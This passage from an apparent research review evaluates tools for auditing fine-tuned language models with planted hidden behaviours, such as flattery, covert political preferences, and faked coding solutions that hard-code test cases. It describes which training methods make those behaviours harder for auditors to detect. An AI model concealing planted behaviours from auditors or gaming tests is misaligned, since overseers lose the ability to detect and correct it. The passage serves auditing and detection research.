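|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Integrated training probably hides a quirk because only a small share of the training examples concern it. For the submarine quirk in OLMo, ordinary DPO used 368 preference pairs, all about the quirk. Integrated training used about 7,000 such pairs among 385,000, so a constant bias towards submarines would have interfered with everything else the model was learning. The choice of reference model may also matter. By default, Szablewski and colleagues compared each model with the one it was trained from. For integrated OLMo models, that is the checkpoint before preference training, so the difference includes everything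 else the model learned during preference training.

One suggested explanation for the distillation results is that data written to plant a quirk has an unnatural style, which leaves its own trace in a model trained on it. A distilled student learns the quirk only from answers in its teacher's usual style, so it doesn't pick up the unnatural one.

The quirk, the base model and the source of the data also affected the results. For example, models with the submarine quirk were harder to interpret when trained on fully synthetic data than when trained on adapted existing data, even though both groups mentioned submarines about equally often.

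Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a quirk. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. This seems to contradict the activation-difference study, but mixing also weakened the planted facts in that study, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the quirk's strength constant. Without mixing, their OLMo baking models also needed only 960 documents, compared with 40,000 in the earlier study, so they may have overfitted less to begin with.

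SAEs gave little valid signal. On general prompts, only one of twelve Gemma models scored above the noise level, and none did when the researchers weighted each feature by how much it had changed. These results are discouraging, but the method was basic. It used one dictionary of 16,384 features at a late layer of a small model, and ranked features by raw change without dividing by their variation between control runs. The score also depended entirely on feature labels, so a feature that caused the quirk but had an unhelpful label would have counted as irrelevant.

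### Hidden or just damaged

Two models can show a quirk equally often but differ in other ways that affect the test. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two baking models with the same rate of false facts. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other kept repeating itself.

They reran two of the tools on 19 of the OLMo models. The more general knowledge a model had kept, the more clearly its quirk appeared when they translated its activations directly into tokens (rank correlation 0.76). Some low scores may therefore reflect damage to the model rather than a well-hidden quirk.

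The pattern was less consistent in their own set of 163 medical models with planted biases about patients. Models with a racial bias revealed more of it if they had kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but models with a gender bias revealed less of it if they had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). All of these results are correlational.

Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend training model organisms with DPO and then scaling the update down. One of their models showed the bias about as often with 80% of the update as with the full update. They advise against mixing in chat data because it leaves a new signature. After mixing, 11.1% of their models' reasoning took the form of bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The activation-difference study, however, recommends mixing in unrelated data to weaken the trace in a model's activations.

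### Methods that only read outputs

A language model that compares two models' answers may be enough to find out what changed. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tests this approach against the method that feeds the answers to Llama 3.3 70B and looks for differences in its SAE features. The baseline uses a language model to list the differences between each pair of answers, then groups similar differences and summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the fine-tuned model gives shorter answers".

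Both methods generated hypotheses from answers to 1,000 real user prompts, and a judge tested them on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, the judge picked the model that showed the described behaviour more strongly, or picked neither. The frequency $f$ is the share of prompts on which the judge picked a model, and the accuracy $a$ is the share of those picks that agreed with the hypothesis. Earlier work had combined the two into a score much like $f(2a-1)$, which can be the same for very different hypotheses. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, as does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time.

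The other three criteria were how interesting each hypothesis was, how abstract it was, and what share of the hypotheses held up on the data they were generated from. Language models rated the first two from 1 to 5.

One test used a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice:

| Hypothesis about the fine-tuned model | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Baseline | 100% | 3.4% |
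| Gives much shorter answers | Baseline | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Presents potentially harmful advice as a simple or overconfident solution | SAE | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Promotes aggressive growth strategies, often in business | SAE | 82.4% | 3.4% |

Overall, the two methods' hypotheses were similar in accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The SAE method was somewhat more accurate on two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (72.3% compared with 63.4%). The baseline's hypotheses were more abstract, with average ratings of 3.8 to 4.3 compared with 2.4 to 3.5, and usually a larger share of them held up on the original data. For Gemini, the baseline reported that the newer version uses tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported that it uses more pipe and hyphen characters.

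Neither method worked on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. The model rarely showed this assumption in its answers. Even on the 57 prompts most likely to reveal it, the original and fine-tuned models each made the assumption less than 7% of the time.

These results show that an SAE is not much better than a language model at summarising text. They are not evidence against studying a model's internals, because the SAE method also uses only text.

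### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark that does include tools for looking inside the changed model. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery and a hidden preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents, then used one of two kinds of further training to stop the model from admitting it, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, questioned each model with one extra tool at a time and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

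With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts and collect the answers. One of these had the model under study continue plain text outside the chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. SAEs added little overall. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

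The training method mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues did not match the models for how often they showed the behaviour, so some of this gap may come from differences in how strong the behaviour was.

SAEs clearly helped in one case, a model that argues against regulating AI. With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Adding SAE features about governance and regulation raised this to 8, but two tools that only read outputs found it in 15. Another model fakes solutions by hard-coding the test cases. The SAE showed features for the format of programming-competition problems, which was a good clue, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent might have followed up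 the clue. The SAE tool also showed only the changed model's strongest features, without subtracting the original's, so it did not measure a signature.

### What the outputs leave out

One objection to these results is that outputs show what changed, but not through which mechanism. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between knowing what models do and knowing how they do it. A language model that reads answers can detect that a fine-tuned model gives dangerous financial advice, but it cannot check whether the advice comes from a toxic persona feature, a sarcasm feature or something else. The cause matters to a developer who wants to block it during training or predict how the model will respond to untested prompts.

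The reply is sound, but it doesn't show that current internal methods find the right mechanism. It also includes the concession that, when the aim is only to describe a change in behaviour, reading outputs often takes fewer resources and works at least as well. Internal methods have to justify the extra resources by answering questions that can't be answered from outputs, and none of these benchmarks includes such a question.

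### A fair test of attribution

A fair test needs models with a known mechanism as well as a known behaviour. The simplest way to build one is to add a feature's direction to a bias, $b\leftarrow b+\alpha d_i$, which makes a steering vector permanent. A harder version uses a rank-one update, $\Delta W=d_i a^\top$, with $d_i$ fixed and $a$ learned. The learned $a$ determines which inputs trigger the update, but the update can only write feature $i$, so a correct attribution at that layer must identify feature $i$. The direction should come from outside the dictionary under test, because otherwise the task is too easy.

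Pairs of models that behave alike but rely on different features would show whether an attribution method reveals anything that the outputs don't. Two models can show the same behaviour equally often through different features, as when Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked 20 features and misalignment later returned through others. If the outputs match closely enough, a method that uses only the outputs can do no better than chance at telling which model had features blocked, but an attribution method should do much better. The test should also include decoys, features that change a lot without contributing to the behaviour, such as the car repair feature in a model trained on wrong car advice.

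When nobody designed the mechanism, the score has to come from interventions on new prompts. The score would be how much of the behaviour the measured change in the named features can produce or remove, compared with how much matched control features can.

The test also has to count false alarms on control fine-tunes, which most current benchmarks leave out. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so an agent can never be right to report that there is nothing to find. Kassem and colleagues report a false positive rate of zero for Delta-Crosscoder on their ten organisms, but they count an organism as a false positive when a method finds no working feature, which is normally called a miss. Suppose one fine-tune in ten has a harmful property, and a method detects 90% of these but also flags 20% of the harmless ones. In 100 fine-tunes, it would flag 9 harmful and 18 harmless ones,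 so two-thirds of its alarms would be false. Twenty controls are too few to be confident that most alarms would be real, because a method that flags none of them could still have a false alarm rate of up to 14% (the 95% upper confidence limit). With 60 controls, the limit falls to about 5%.

Evaluations should measure agreement across seeds separately from interpretability scores. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained their baking models, the interpretability scores barely changed, but two runs can get the same score with different features. A better test would be to retrain both the model organism and the dictionary several times and compare the explanations. The groups of features a method identifies should overlap much more between repeats than between unrelated fine-tunes. A second team should run some of the repeats, since Lim and Pavlidis found that two versions of the Connectivity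 Map often disagreed about the same drug.

These checks should cover model organisms made with several training methods, including integrated training and distillation, and should confirm that the organisms still work as normal models. The baseline should be a language model that sees only the two models' answers and the dictionary's feature labels, and guesses which features are responsible for the differences. If intervening on the guessed features works as well as intervening on those an attribution method selects, measuring the activations has added nothing.
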